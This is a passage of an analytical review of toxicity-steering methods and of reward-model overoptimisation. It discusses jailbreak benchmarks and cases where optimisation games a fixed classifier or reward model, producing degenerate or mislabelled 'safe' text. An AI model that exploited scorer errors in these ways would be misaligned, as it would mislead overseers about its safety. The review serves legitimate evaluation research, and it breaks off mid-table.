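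| Llama 3.1-8B | β = 75 | 0.184 / 0.194 | 0.123 / 0.127 |
| Gemma 2-2B | β = 50 | 0.151 / 0.206 | 0.112 / 0.145 |
| Qwen3-4B | β = 10 | 0.144 / 0.275 | 0.091 / 0.237 |

Most of the reduction in toxicity also appears under Detoxify. Saglam and Kalogerias say that the unsteered models score about the same under Detoxify as under Perspective, so steering would lower GPT-2's Detoxify score from about 0.6 to 0.114. TIDE's low scores therefore don't come mainly from quirks that only Perspective has.

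TIDE's lead over RAD carries over less well to Detoxify. On GPT-2, it shrinks from 25% under Perspective to 6%, and it also shrinks a little on Llama and Gemma. It grows on Qwen3, but that comparison uses RAD at its weakest setting, which had lowered the average maximum score under Perspective only from 0.341 to 0.275.

The smaller lead on GPT-2 is consistent with TIDE benefiting from errors specific to Perspective. TIDE keeps texts because Perspective gives them low scores, so its output over-represents texts that Perspective underrates. A classifier that doesn't share those errors would rate those texts higher.

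Other explanations are possible, however. Detoxify's scores may bunch together near zero, which would compress any difference. The difference could also be partly noise, since the paper reports no error bars for this check. If we guess that the maximum score has a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts, the standard error of the difference between two separate samples of 1,199 prompts would be about 0.008, compared with an observed difference of 0.007. The true standard error is probably somewhat smaller because both methods used the same prompts.

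Detoxify may also favour RAD, because the two may share training data. Deng and Raffel trained RAD's reward model on about two million comments from Jigsaw's Unintended Bias competition. According to Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, each of the three Detoxify models was trained on data from one Jigsaw competition, and Unitary lists Unintended Bias as the source for the "unbiased" model. Saglam and Kalogerias don't name the Detoxify model they used, but if it was the "unbiased" one, the judge and RAD's reward model were trained on the same comments.

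Perspective and Detoxify are related too. The Unintended Bias comments belong to the Civil Comments collection, as Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "civil_comments"* indicates by linking to the competition. VentureBeat reports that data sets like this one underpin Perspective, and Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* confirms that the company publicly shared training data for its models. The overlap in comments may be small, because Hartmann and colleagues put the training data for Perspective's multilingual version at 38 million records, about 19 times the size of the competition data. But both sets of labels follow Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, so both classifiers could easily give a low score to a text that is hostile without being rude in the usual way.

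The Detoxify check is therefore good evidence that the search isn't finding strange texts that fool only Perspective, but it is weak evidence about harmful text that classifiers trained on Jigsaw's labels tend to miss.

### TSA and the moderation score

TSA uses the OpenAI Moderation API both to guide the search and to judge the result. Saglam and Kalogerias tested it mainly on 2,000 prompts from the WildJailbreak benchmark, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's safety training. The table shows the scores and how many prompts led to answers that the API flagged.

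| Model | Prompts flagged | Mean score | Highest score after TSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17 → 0 | 0.023 → 0.009 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-14B | 165 → 0 | 0.097 → 0.023 | 0.100 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 218 → 0 | 0.106 → 0.012 | 0.098 |
| Phi-3.5-4B | 126 → 0 | 0.081 → 0.019 | 0.099 |
| Gemma 3-1B | 278 → 59 | 0.137 → 0.065 | 0.844 |

For four of the five models, the highest remaining score is almost exactly 0.1, the threshold at which TSA stops searching, so the maximum mostly reflects the stopping rule. When Saglam and Kalogerias lowered the threshold to 0.01, Llama's mean score fell to 0.001 in fewer than two steps on average.

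The zeros in the first column also follow almost automatically from a successful search. OpenAI doesn't publish the score at which the API flags a text, but it seems to be well above 0.1 in at least some categories. On a set of harmless prompts, for example, GPT-OSS's highest score was 0.270, and none of its answers were flagged. Any text that satisfies TSA's stopping rule is therefore unlikely to be flagged. The search can fail, as the Gemma 3 results show. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that this model's embeddings may be too small, or its safety training too limited, for a safe answer to lie nearby.

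The other defences tested on Llama left many more flagged answers. SmoothLLM, which changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote, left 122. AdaSteer, which steers activations, left 85, and RESTA left 199. On HarmBench, a set of 400 direct harmful requests, Llama had 17 flagged answers without a defence, 13 with SmoothLLM, 22 with AdaSteer, 25 with RESTA and none with TSA. TSA also removed all 16 flagged answers from GPT-OSS and all eight from Phi-3.5, and cut Gemma 3's from 42 to 14.

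None of these rival methods uses the Moderation API. A much simpler method that used it to replace every flagged answer with a stock refusal would also end with no flagged answers. TSA instead has the model write a new answer, so its value over such a filter depends on whether that answer is good.

A low moderation score doesn't show whether the model complied, because it measures only harmful content in the answer. Saglam and Kalogerias point out that a refusal can score high if it repeats the harmful request, while a substantive but harmless answer scores low. An irrelevant or garbled answer would probably score low too. The paper reports no measure of fluency or helpfulness, so its zero scores could come from very different mixtures of refusals, useful answers and nonsense.

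This also weakens the paper's check on harmless requests. Saglam and Kalogerias ran TSA on 210 prompts that look like attacks but ask for nothing harmful. Moderation scores did not rise, so they concluded that TSA leaves safe answers intact. But scores would also stay low if the model began refusing these requests. TSA's design is better evidence, because it doesn't steer when the original answer scores below 0.1. The median score on these prompts was at most 0.006 before steering, so most of the answers can't have changed.

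For the same reason, TSA cannot correct harmful answers that the API missed. With Llama, 1,782 of the 2,000 adversarial prompts led to no flagged answer. Some of those answers may have been harmful but scored below 0.1, and TSA would have returned them unchanged. The API also scored only the first 128 tokens of each answer. Saglam and Kalogerias consider this enough because any harmful passage within that window produces a high score, but an answer could become harmful after that point.

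### The argument about circularity

In their review of how researchers have used Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues argue that the field has been rewarding the classifier's errors. They describe researchers using Perspective to label training data, to label the benchmarks on which they test the resulting models, and to score the models' output. If Perspective wrongly treats some group's way of speaking as toxic, a model that learns to avoid speaking that way gets a better score, and the evaluation misses the error because it relies on the same classifier. They conclude that a measuring instrument must be independent of what it evaluates.

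The reasoning seems right, but Hartmann and colleagues do not measure the size of the effect, and they acknowledge that this part of their case rests on qualitative evidence. One of their examples, DExperts, also fits the argument only loosely. It was trained on comments that people labelled under Jigsaw's scheme, so it shares Perspective's definition of toxicity but was not trained on Perspective's scores. DeStein fits better, since it uses Perspective both to select the 500 toxic texts behind its steering direction and to score its output. TIDE fits better still, because Perspective's score determines when the search for each text ends.

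Using one classifier in both roles doesn't always distort the result much. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrote toxic training texts and used Detoxify to help rank the rewrites. They then trained models on the chosen texts and graded those models with Detoxify. For GPT2-XL, the toxic rate fell from 0.54 to 0.18. But when they tested the ranking step on its own, choosing among three rewrites gave a slightly higher toxic rate than using a single one (0.28 against 0.26). The ranking also counted similarity to the original text, which may have cancelled out any gain. The risk of distortion depends on how strongly a method selects for a low score, so it is greater for TIDE and TSA, which select only for that.

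Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge that TIDE has access to what they call the "ground-truth oracle", unlike the methods they compare it with, but argue that it would work with any continuous scorer. TSA supports this claim because it applies the same search to a different classifier. The Detoxify check supports it less directly, because the search still used Perspective. Optimising against Detoxify and grading with Perspective would have been a useful second test.

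Even if the reply is correct, it doesn't show that Perspective is trustworthy. A method that can lower any score will also lower a score that has little to do with safety. That generality is a good reason to use the method once a trustworthy scorer exists. Calling Perspective the ground truth hides the problem, because it treats the proxy as the target.

The missing evidence has to come from human ratings, and neither paper reports any, in the main text or the appendices. The TSA paper has no second classifier either. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026) recommends reporting wins on automatic measures separately from human preferences, so that readers don't mistake one for the other. A basic human check need not take much work. For *CausalDetox* (2026), two of the paper's authors rated outputs for 60 prompts without knowing which method had produced them.

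## What did human raters find in detoxified text?

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind published the most thorough human evidence in September 2021. Their raters found that detoxified text was less toxic on average, and that most of the texts Perspective still scored as highly toxic were harmless. The study is five years old and its language model is small by current standards, but later work with human ratings is much less thorough.

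### How the study worked

Welbl and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of English web text, and tried three ways to make it less toxic. The first was training-set filtering, in which they removed every document that Perspective scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. The second, a test-time filter, drew up to four samples and checked them with a separate classifier based on BERT, an older language model from Google. The third, PPLM, shifts the model's hidden states as it generates text.

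Only the last two methods steer text at inference time. Training-set filtering uses a fixed classifier's scores to push a model towards low-scoring text, so its results are relevant here even though it doesn't search over outputs.

For the human evaluation, the researchers prepared 300 continuations per setting, each at most 100 tokens long and ending at a sentence boundary. The usual 20-token limit often gives a reader too little context and can cut off a word so that the remaining letters look like a swear word. With the undetoxified model, scores and human ratings tended to agree better on longer texts. TIDE's published results use the 20-token limit, so this source of error may affect them too.

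High toxicity scores are rare after detoxification, so the researchers oversampled high-scoring texts. They drew 15% of the sample from texts scoring at least 0.75 and another 15% from texts scoring between 0.5 and 0.75. When they estimated each model's overall toxicity, they weighted the ratings to correct for the oversampling.

At least three annotators from a pool of 49 rated each text, judging whether the continuation added to the toxicity of the prompt. In one example from the instructions, the prompt reads "Poor people don't deserve to live" and the model adds "in nice houses". The added words are harmless on their own, but they complete an insult, so the right label is "toxic". The researchers counted "toxic" and "very toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, discarded the "not sure" answers (about 1%), and averaged the rest.

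Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the undetoxified model and 0.48 across all settings. This measure of agreement among raters is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Both values are similar to those in other studies of toxicity, but they still reflect considerable disagreement. The instructions did not make clear how to rate sarcasm, neutral reports of violence, or rudeness towards hateful groups such as Nazis.

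### Average toxicity fell

The table shows the toxic rate according to Perspective, measured in the usual way over 25 short continuations. The last two columns give the rank correlation between each classifier's scores and the human ratings.

| Setting | Toxic rate, toxic prompts | Toxic rate, non-toxic prompts | Perspective and people | BERT and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detoxification | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
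| Training filter, 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Training filter, 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Training filter, 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Test-time filter | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Training filter 0.05 and test-time filter | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| All three methods | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Combining the methods almost eliminated toxicity as Perspective measures it, and the human ratings moved in the same direction. When Welbl and colleagues plotted each setting's average human score against its average Perspective score, they found a "direct and largely monotonic relation".

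This is reassuring for anyone who uses a classifier to rank methods that differ a lot, but less so for close comparisons. Once the toxic rate is 0.01, as it was with both filters and with all three methods, Perspective has almost nothing left to measure, and the researchers doubted that further reductions would mean anything to readers.

### Most of the remaining high scores were false alarms

Welbl and colleagues then looked only at continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75. According to their summary, the average Perspective score in this group stayed at about 0.85 regardless of the intervention, while the average human score fell close to zero as the intervention became stronger. After strong detoxification, people judged most of these high-scoring texts to be harmless.

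The figure for the strongest intervention, which combined all three methods, is based on only three samples because the researchers could find no more in the top score band. The other settings should have had about 45 each, which is enough to show a large drop but not to measure it precisely. The trend across settings is therefore more convincing than the figure for the combined methods.

Some of the false alarms the paper lists are hard to explain, such as a description of a Belgian-style ale that scored 0.90 and an advertisement for double bass lessons that scored 0.95. The prompts could be responsible. The researchers sorted texts into score bands using the prompt and continuation together, while the annotators rated only the continuation. If the listed scores also include the prompt, a toxic prompt followed by harmless text would look like a false alarm even though Perspective had made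 no mistake. The main result probably does not have this problem, because the caption of the chart for scores above 0.75 refers to the toxicity of the continuation.

Other false alarms follow a familiar pattern and involve text that mentions minority groups. In the model trained with the strictest filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% for the undetoxified model. The share containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. Filtering removed much of the toxic text, so harmless text that Perspective misjudges made up more of what remained above the threshold. The increase doesn't mean that the filtered model wrote about gay people more often. One author inspected 50 flagged continuations of this kind and judged 32% to be false alarms and 34% to be toxic, with the rest unclear.

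### Did the optimised classifier lose agreement fastest?

The correlations in the table give mixed support to the idea that a classifier's scores stop matching human judgement mainly when a method optimises against that classifier. Training-set filtering used Perspective, and at the strictest threshold Perspective's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.49 to 0.30, while BERT's fell only from 0.59 to 0.54. But the test-time filter used BERT, and there Perspective's correlation fell to 0.35 while BERT's rose by 0.03. With about 300 texts per setting, BERT's rise could easily be noise, but Perspective's fall of 0.14 is harder to dismiss.

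Adding PPLM to the two filters, the strongest combination, raised Perspective's correlation with human ratings from 0.17 back to 0.49. This may be because correlations depend on how widely the scores are spread, and this setting had almost no texts at the top of the scale, where Perspective was making most of its mistakes. The paper doesn't test this explanation. In this study, agreement fell as optimisation got stronger for high-scoring texts, but not on every measure.

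### What about text with low scores?

The false alarms were texts that human raters judged less harmful than their Perspective scores indicated. They are not evidence that detoxified models produce harmful text that gets low scores.

The average ratings are more informative about misses, because the researchers weighted them to match each model's natural output, which mostly scores low. If detoxification had merely replaced openly toxic text with toxic text that Perspective underrates, the average human rating would have stayed high. It fell, so detoxification can't have made many replacements of this kind.

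Correlations within the score bands are consistent with this. For non-toxic prompts, the strictest training filter raised the correlation in the lowest band from 0.28 to 0.38 and lowered it in the highest from −0.11 to −0.33. For toxic prompts, the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.59 in the lowest band and fell from 0.65 to 0.13 in the highest. Some of these groups must contain only about a dozen texts, so the exact values mean little. Still, nothing suggests that Perspective got worse at the bottom of the scale.

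I wouldn't extend this reassurance to TIDE or TSA. The test-time filter chose among at most four samples, which moves the output no more than 0.64 nats from the original model, and it didn't use Perspective to choose. A method that searches until Perspective gives a low score is much more likely to select toxic text that Perspective misses. Welbl and colleagues did not test such a method, and they do not report a miss rate for the methods they tested.

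### What detoxification cost

The annotators also rated whether each text was grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with its prompt. Every setting scored within about four percentage points of the undetoxified model. PPLM's scores are slightly inflated because the researchers removed degenerate, highly repetitive samples before the annotators saw them.

Other measures did show damage. A language model's loss on existing text is the logarithm of its perplexity, and it is higher when the model predicts the text less well. With the strictest training filter, loss rose by 0.9 on the documents that Perspective rated as toxic, which is more or less the filter's purpose, but it also rose by 0.17, or 7%, on the documents least likely to be toxic. Overall, the filtered model predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting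 words from long passages, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, below the smaller model's 41.9%.

Training on filtered text also made the model slightly worse at recognising toxicity. The F1 of PPLM's small classifier dropped from 0.78 to 0.73 when the researchers attached it to the model trained on strictly filtered text. Filtering the training set may therefore weaken methods that depend on a model's ability to recognise toxicity.

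Filtering harmed the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Afterwards, its loss rose more on the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans originally had the lowest loss, but the loss on these rose the most. Loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in what the researchers call White-Aligned English. The model was already worse at African-American English before filtering (5.53 against 4.77), probably because C4 contains very little of it. Perspective is known to overestimate the toxicity of this dialect, and the filter seems to have passed that bias on to the model.

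### Why a small change in loss can hide a large bias

Welbl and colleagues also proved that loss can be nearly blind to what a test-time filter does. Suppose that the filter accepts a text *x* with probability *c*(*x*), which is never below some small number ε, and otherwise draws again. If *p* is the original model's distribution, the filtered one is

*p*′(*x*) = *p*(*x*)*c*(*x*)/*Z*,

where *Z* is the overall acceptance rate. Since *Z* is at most 1 and *c*(*x*) is at least ε, *p*′(*x*) is at least ε*p*(*x*). Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens *n* shows that filtering can raise the loss per token by at most

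−(1/*n*) ln ε.

If a badly biased filter rejected all but one in a hundred million texts about actresses (ε = 10⁻⁸), the model would in practice never write about actresses again. Yet the loss on a 1,000-token biography of an actress could rise by no more than 18.4/1,000, or about 0.018 per token, which is roughly a tenth of the increase that the strict training filter caused on harmless documents. The limit is this low because the penalty for rejection applies only once per text and is averaged over all its tokens. For a 20-token text the limit is 0.92 per token, which would be much easier to notice.

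A large gap in loss between groups is therefore evidence of bias, but a small gap isn't evidence of fairness. The same caution applies to any steering study that relies on perplexity.

### Prompts in two dialects

Welbl and colleagues tested whether the dialect bias affected what the model writes by using tweets in both dialects as prompts. They had people rate 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect. The table shows the average human ratings, with standard errors in brackets, alongside Perspective's toxic rates.

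| Model and measure | African-American English | White-Aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| No detoxification, Perspective toxic rate | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| No detoxification, human average | 0.11 (0.04) | 0.10 (0.02) |
| Training filter 0.05, Perspective toxic rate | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Training filter 0.05, human average | 0.02 (0.03) | 0.04 (0.04) |

Perspective detected more toxicity in text generated from prompts in African-American English, both before and after filtering. The human raters found about the same amount for both dialects, which suggests that the gap comes at least partly from the classifier.

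The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because the toxic rate depends on each prompt's worst continuation, which exaggerates small differences between single texts, while the human figure is an average over single texts. The human ratings are also imprecise. For the undetoxified model, the standard error of the difference between dialects is about 0.045, so the data are compatible with a true gap of almost 0.1 in either direction. However, the instructions did not remind annotators to consider dialect, a reminder other researchers have used to reduce bias in ratings. If anything, leaving it out should have made a gap between the dialects more likely to appear.

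Xu, Pathak and colleagues had studied the same problem a few months earlier in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). Their design was stronger in one respect, because they used pairs of tweets with the same content in each dialect. They detoxified GPT-2 with PPLM, GeDi, further training on non-toxic text, and a filter that returned the least toxic of ten samples.

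With PPLM, perplexity doubled on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English but more than quadrupled on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Plain GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English, and that ratio rose to almost 400 as Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's steering strength.

That number probably overstates how much worse the text is for readers. Perplexity rises sharply if a model gives a few tokens of an existing tweet almost no probability, even when the model's output is still readable. At GeDi's recommended strength, perplexity on the tweets was nearly infinite, yet the raters in GeDi's own paper thought its output was at least as well written as GPT-2's.

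Crowdworkers compared each detoxified model's continuations with plain GPT-2's for 50 prompts in each dialect, with three people rating each pair. Xu and colleagues report that every method reduced toxicity, but more than 80% of annotators found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt, and only the model with further training matched GPT-2 for fluency. Quality was consistently lower for African-American English, where raters preferred GeDi's text for relevance half as often as they did for the same content in White-Aligned English.

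Filtering finished text changes its perplexity, as the bound above implies, though often only slightly. Xu and colleagues assumed it doesn't, so they left the filter out of their perplexity results. The crowdworkers nevertheless rated the filtered text as less fluent than GPT-2's, noticing a loss of fluency that the automatic measure could not have shown.

This also seems to contradict Welbl and colleagues, whose annotators saw almost no loss of quality. The two studies used different models, prompts and steering strengths, but the format of the question may also matter. Welbl's annotators judged one text at a time with three possible answers, and nearly every text got the highest rating. The crowdworkers had to choose the better of two texts, which reveals small differences.

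### GeDi and DExperts

The papers that introduced GeDi and DExperts both include human evaluations of toxicity. Krause and colleagues had people rate 100 texts per model, and the raters found GeDi's text less toxic than GPT-2's and no worse written. On a toxicity scale from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), GPT-2 averaged 1.45 and the two versions of GeDi averaged 1.17 and 1.13. For linguistic quality, on a scale from 1 to 4, GPT-2 scored 3.23 and the GeDi versions scored 3.44 and 3.25.

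The appendix describes an early problem that those ratings don't reflect. One version of GeDi sometimes stopped mid-sentence. Krause and colleagues think this happened because the guide model could not assign a high probability to a text being non-toxic until it had ended, so the steering favoured ending it early. They fixed this by building in an assumption that the text is non-toxic. Stopping early had improved the guide model's score in a way no reader would want, and the researchers noticed because they were reading the output.

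To evaluate DExperts, Liu and colleagues collected 960 comparisons on 120 non-toxic prompts, each judged by three raters. Raters called DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 "10% more often than the other way around", and judged the two equally fluent. DExperts also beat GeDi, PPLM and a model with further training on non-toxic text.

The ten per cent figure cannot be compared directly with the Perspective results, where the toxic rate fell from 0.520 to 0.128, because the two measure different things. If all prompts were equally risky, a toxic rate of 0.520 over 25 continuations would mean that only about 3% of single continuations scored above 0.5. In most of the pairs that people compared, neither text would then have been toxic by that standard. If the figure means a lead of ten percentage points, such rare texts could not fully explain it, so the raters probably also noticed milder differences.

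*Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (2022) reported that 45 crowdworkers rated text from its classifier-guided method as less toxic and more fluent than text from GeDi and DExperts, but saw no difference in coherence.

All of these evaluations support the view that steering reduces toxicity for readers as well as for classifiers. They provide little evidence about whether the classifier stays reliable, because none reports how closely human ratings match classifier scores on individual texts. The researchers were also comparing their own methods with others, so they had an interest in the result.

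### Recent studies

Human ratings of text steered by a classifier or guard model are hard to find in work from 2025 and 2026. Cost and the strain on raters are two likely reasons. When Welbl and colleagues surveyed their annotators, 62% said at some point that the task had harmed their well-being more than similar work without toxic text.

The closest recent match is *CausalDetox*, which adds steering vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a model that relate tokens to one another. In blind human ratings of LLaMA-3-8B's responses to 60 prompts, average toxicity was 0.240 without steering, 0.203 with an older steering method and 0.184 with the new one. Fluency fell from 1.89 to 1.79 with the new method, on a scale from 0 to 2.

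The human score fell by 23% and the Detoxify score by about 26%, averaged over the three sets of prompts, so the classifier and the raters agreed well on the size of the improvement. But the human score fell by only 0.056, which across 60 texts amounts to three or four texts and is well within chance. The method also doesn't use Detoxify's scores to steer, so the result can't show what happens when a search targets the classifier.

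In the same paper, stronger steering made the text almost entirely non-toxic but barely readable. When the researchers doubled the steering strength and applied it to 72 heads, LLaMA's Detoxify score on one dataset fell from 0.475 to 0.011, and its fluency score, judged by GPT-4o-mini, fell from 1.47 to 0.45. Human raters saw only text from the moderate setting.

*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme version of this failure. Knowledge editing changes a few of the model's parameters to stop a particular harmful behaviour, rather than steering the model at inference time. After strong edits, several models answered harmful requests with almost nothing but repetition, such as "Car. Car. Car." The safety classifier, Gemini 2.0 Flash, counted such answers as safe.

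Dong and colleagues also had people check the classifier, but comparing safety labels alone might not expose this problem. A person asked only whether "Car. Car. Car." is harmful would also say no. Raters can catch this kind of failure only if they are asked to judge quality as well as safety.

There is more human evidence on rewriting, where a system turns a toxic sentence into a polite one. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) uses human scores for 16,600 rewrites by 20 systems in nine languages. These systems have an original sentence to preserve, so their results don't transfer directly to steering, but they reveal an error that toxicity scores can miss.

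In *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, 31 people compared two rewrites of each of 60 sentences. One rewrite changed only the harmful words, while the other could change the whole sentence. The raters preferred the freer rewrite for 39 sentences and the narrow one for 15. Their most common reason for preferring the freer rewrite was that the narrow one had not removed enough of the harm. Deleting an insult can leave a hostile claim intact, and a classifier that relies heavily on offensive words may well give such a sentence a low toxicity score. When people preferred the narrow rewrite, they mostly said that the other had changed too much.

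The raters' preferences also depended on how harmful the sentence was. For sentences the researchers had grouped as strongly harmful, the narrow rewrite won 14 times and the freer one 13 times, but for milder sentences the freer rewrite won 26 to 1. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, judging the same 60 pairs, also preferred the freer rewrites overall, but their preferences showed little difference between the two groups.

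## Do other fixed scorers diverge from better judges in the same way?

In most published experiments, optimising a language model hard against a fixed reward model first improves its text and then makes it worse. These experiments cover a much wider range of optimisation strength than the human studies of detoxified text. However, most use a larger reward model as the better judge, some use answer keys, and few use people.

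### Summaries judged by people

*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) provides the main evidence from human judges. Stiennon and colleagues had people compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model to predict which summary people would prefer, and then froze it. They trained a summariser against the frozen model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a language model's parameters by trial and error to raise a score. A penalty on KL divergence from the starting model kept the summariser close to it. By varying the penalty, they produced a series of summarisers optimised to different degrees.

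Labellers compared each summariser's output with summaries written by the posts' authors. The KL divergence ranged from zero to about 250 nats. Light optimisation raised the share of summaries that people preferred. With stronger optimisation, that share peaked and then fell a long way, while the share predicted by the reward model kept rising. With the strongest optimisation, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences, and the summaries were garbled and misspelt.

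The same paper tested ROUGE, a formula that scores a summary by the words it shares with a reference summary. When the researchers used ROUGE to choose among samples, human preference peaked sooner and at a lower level than with the reward models, so the reversal isn't limited to neural networks.

This is strong evidence that the pattern can occur with real raters, but it comes from one task and an early version of the reward model. It also involves far more optimisation than sampling can provide, because best-of-n would need about e²⁵¹ samples to reach 250 nats.

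### A larger reward model in place of people

Measuring such a curve with people is expensive because each point needs many comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a reward model with six billion parameters as the reference. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers then trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy.

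Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, and let *R* be the average gold reward minus that of the starting model. The fitted curves are

best-of-n: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes how fast the text improves at first, and β describes how much the proxy's errors reduce that improvement.

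For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at *d* = α/β. This is twice the value of *d* at the peak, so the gain disappears at four times the peak's KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) and the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so the decline under best-of-n can be very slow. The table applies the best-of-n formula to an invented proxy whose peak is at 3 nats.

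| Samples (*n*) | KL divergence in nats | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 71% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 95% |
| 54 | 3.01 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 84% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 32% |

A developer using this proxy would see no sign of a problem up to 16 samples, and would lose only a sixth of the best possible gain at 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it predicted the gold reward well when they tested it at 60,000.

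Larger proxies had a smaller β, so gold reward fell less under optimisation against them. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, whereas using 8,000 different ones improved the proxy substantially. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect. A six-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

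Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so they warn against using KL divergence to compare the strength of different methods. When they plotted the gold reward against the proxy's score, the two methods looked more alike.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, so the scores for a single prompt may not follow them. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge". Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher and the gold model much lower. At *n* = 30,000 the answer was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it 0.55, above the sponge's 0.48.

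Most people would choose the sponge, so the gold model can be wrong too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between the gold model and what people want. They add that the proxies and the gold model may make correlated errors, since all of them are reward models. Both problems could make the decline look milder than it would to human raters.

### Later tests of the curve

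*Direct alignment* methods train a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested such methods with GPT-4 as the judge. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted GPT-4's win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in *d*, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula, so these data support a rise and fall in win rate but don't settle the exact formula.

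In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design with current models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of training comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000, and evaluated each proxy on 128 prompts with 8,192 responses each. For every proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-*n* reached at any *n*.

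This peak grew roughly in line with √(log *M*). If it were exactly proportional, 500 times as much data would raise the peak by only 40%. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, √(log *M*) fitted with R² = 0.992, but log *M* fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and slightly better when that proxy's labels were noisy. With either formula, more preference data raises the peak slowly, and optimising past the peak brings no further gain and may do harm.

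Aouad and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. An optimiser with a budget of *K* nats can gain at most σ√(2*K*), even with a perfect scorer. The number of comparisons, *M*, also limits the gain, because comparisons carry information only about the responses they include. When *M* is large, this limit is about σ√(2 log(*pM*)), where *p* is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two limits applies. The good fit is somewhat surprising, because the model treats responses as unrelated, whereas a real reward model can generalise from one response to similar ones. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

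### Proxies that did not all peak

The rise and fall does not always occur. Khalaf and colleagues used a gold model called AlpacaRM, trained on human preferences, and 32 proxies with only 44 million parameters each. They trained the proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 preference pairs, with either clean labels or 25% random label noise, and used four random seeds for each combination. Each proxy scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, enough to follow best-of-n to very large *n*.

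In some runs, the gold reward showed the familiar peak and decline as *n* increased. This happened even with proxies trained on 10,000 and 20,000 cleanly labelled pairs, and it was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data. In other runs, the gold reward fell as soon as *n* rose above 1. With some proxies trained on 20,000 or 80,000 noisy pairs, it fell or stayed flat at small and moderate *n*, then rose at large *n*. Khalaf and colleagues call this "reward grokking" but do not explain it.

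Going from one sample to two changes the average gold reward by twice the covariance between a response's gold reward and its percentile under the proxy. If the gold reward falls at this first step, the proxy must therefore rank ordinary responses slightly backwards. This immediate decline is not over-optimisation in the usual sense, because it happens before any search has reached unusual text.

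Noise alone seems unlikely to cause this, since most of the labels should still be right. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that with a large training set the proxy's errors may appear early, making the gold reward fall immediately. That is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' finding that more data reduces over-optimisation. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that a little optimisation against an untested scorer is safe.

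### Right and wrong answers

Tasks with known answers remove doubt about whether the reference can be trusted. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used best-of-*n* to choose among Llama 3.2-3B's answers to reasoning questions, scoring them with OASST, a general reward model for assistant responses. The table compares the best accuracy at any *n* with the accuracy at *n* = 512.

| Benchmark | Best accuracy | Accuracy at *n* = 512 |
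|---|---|---|
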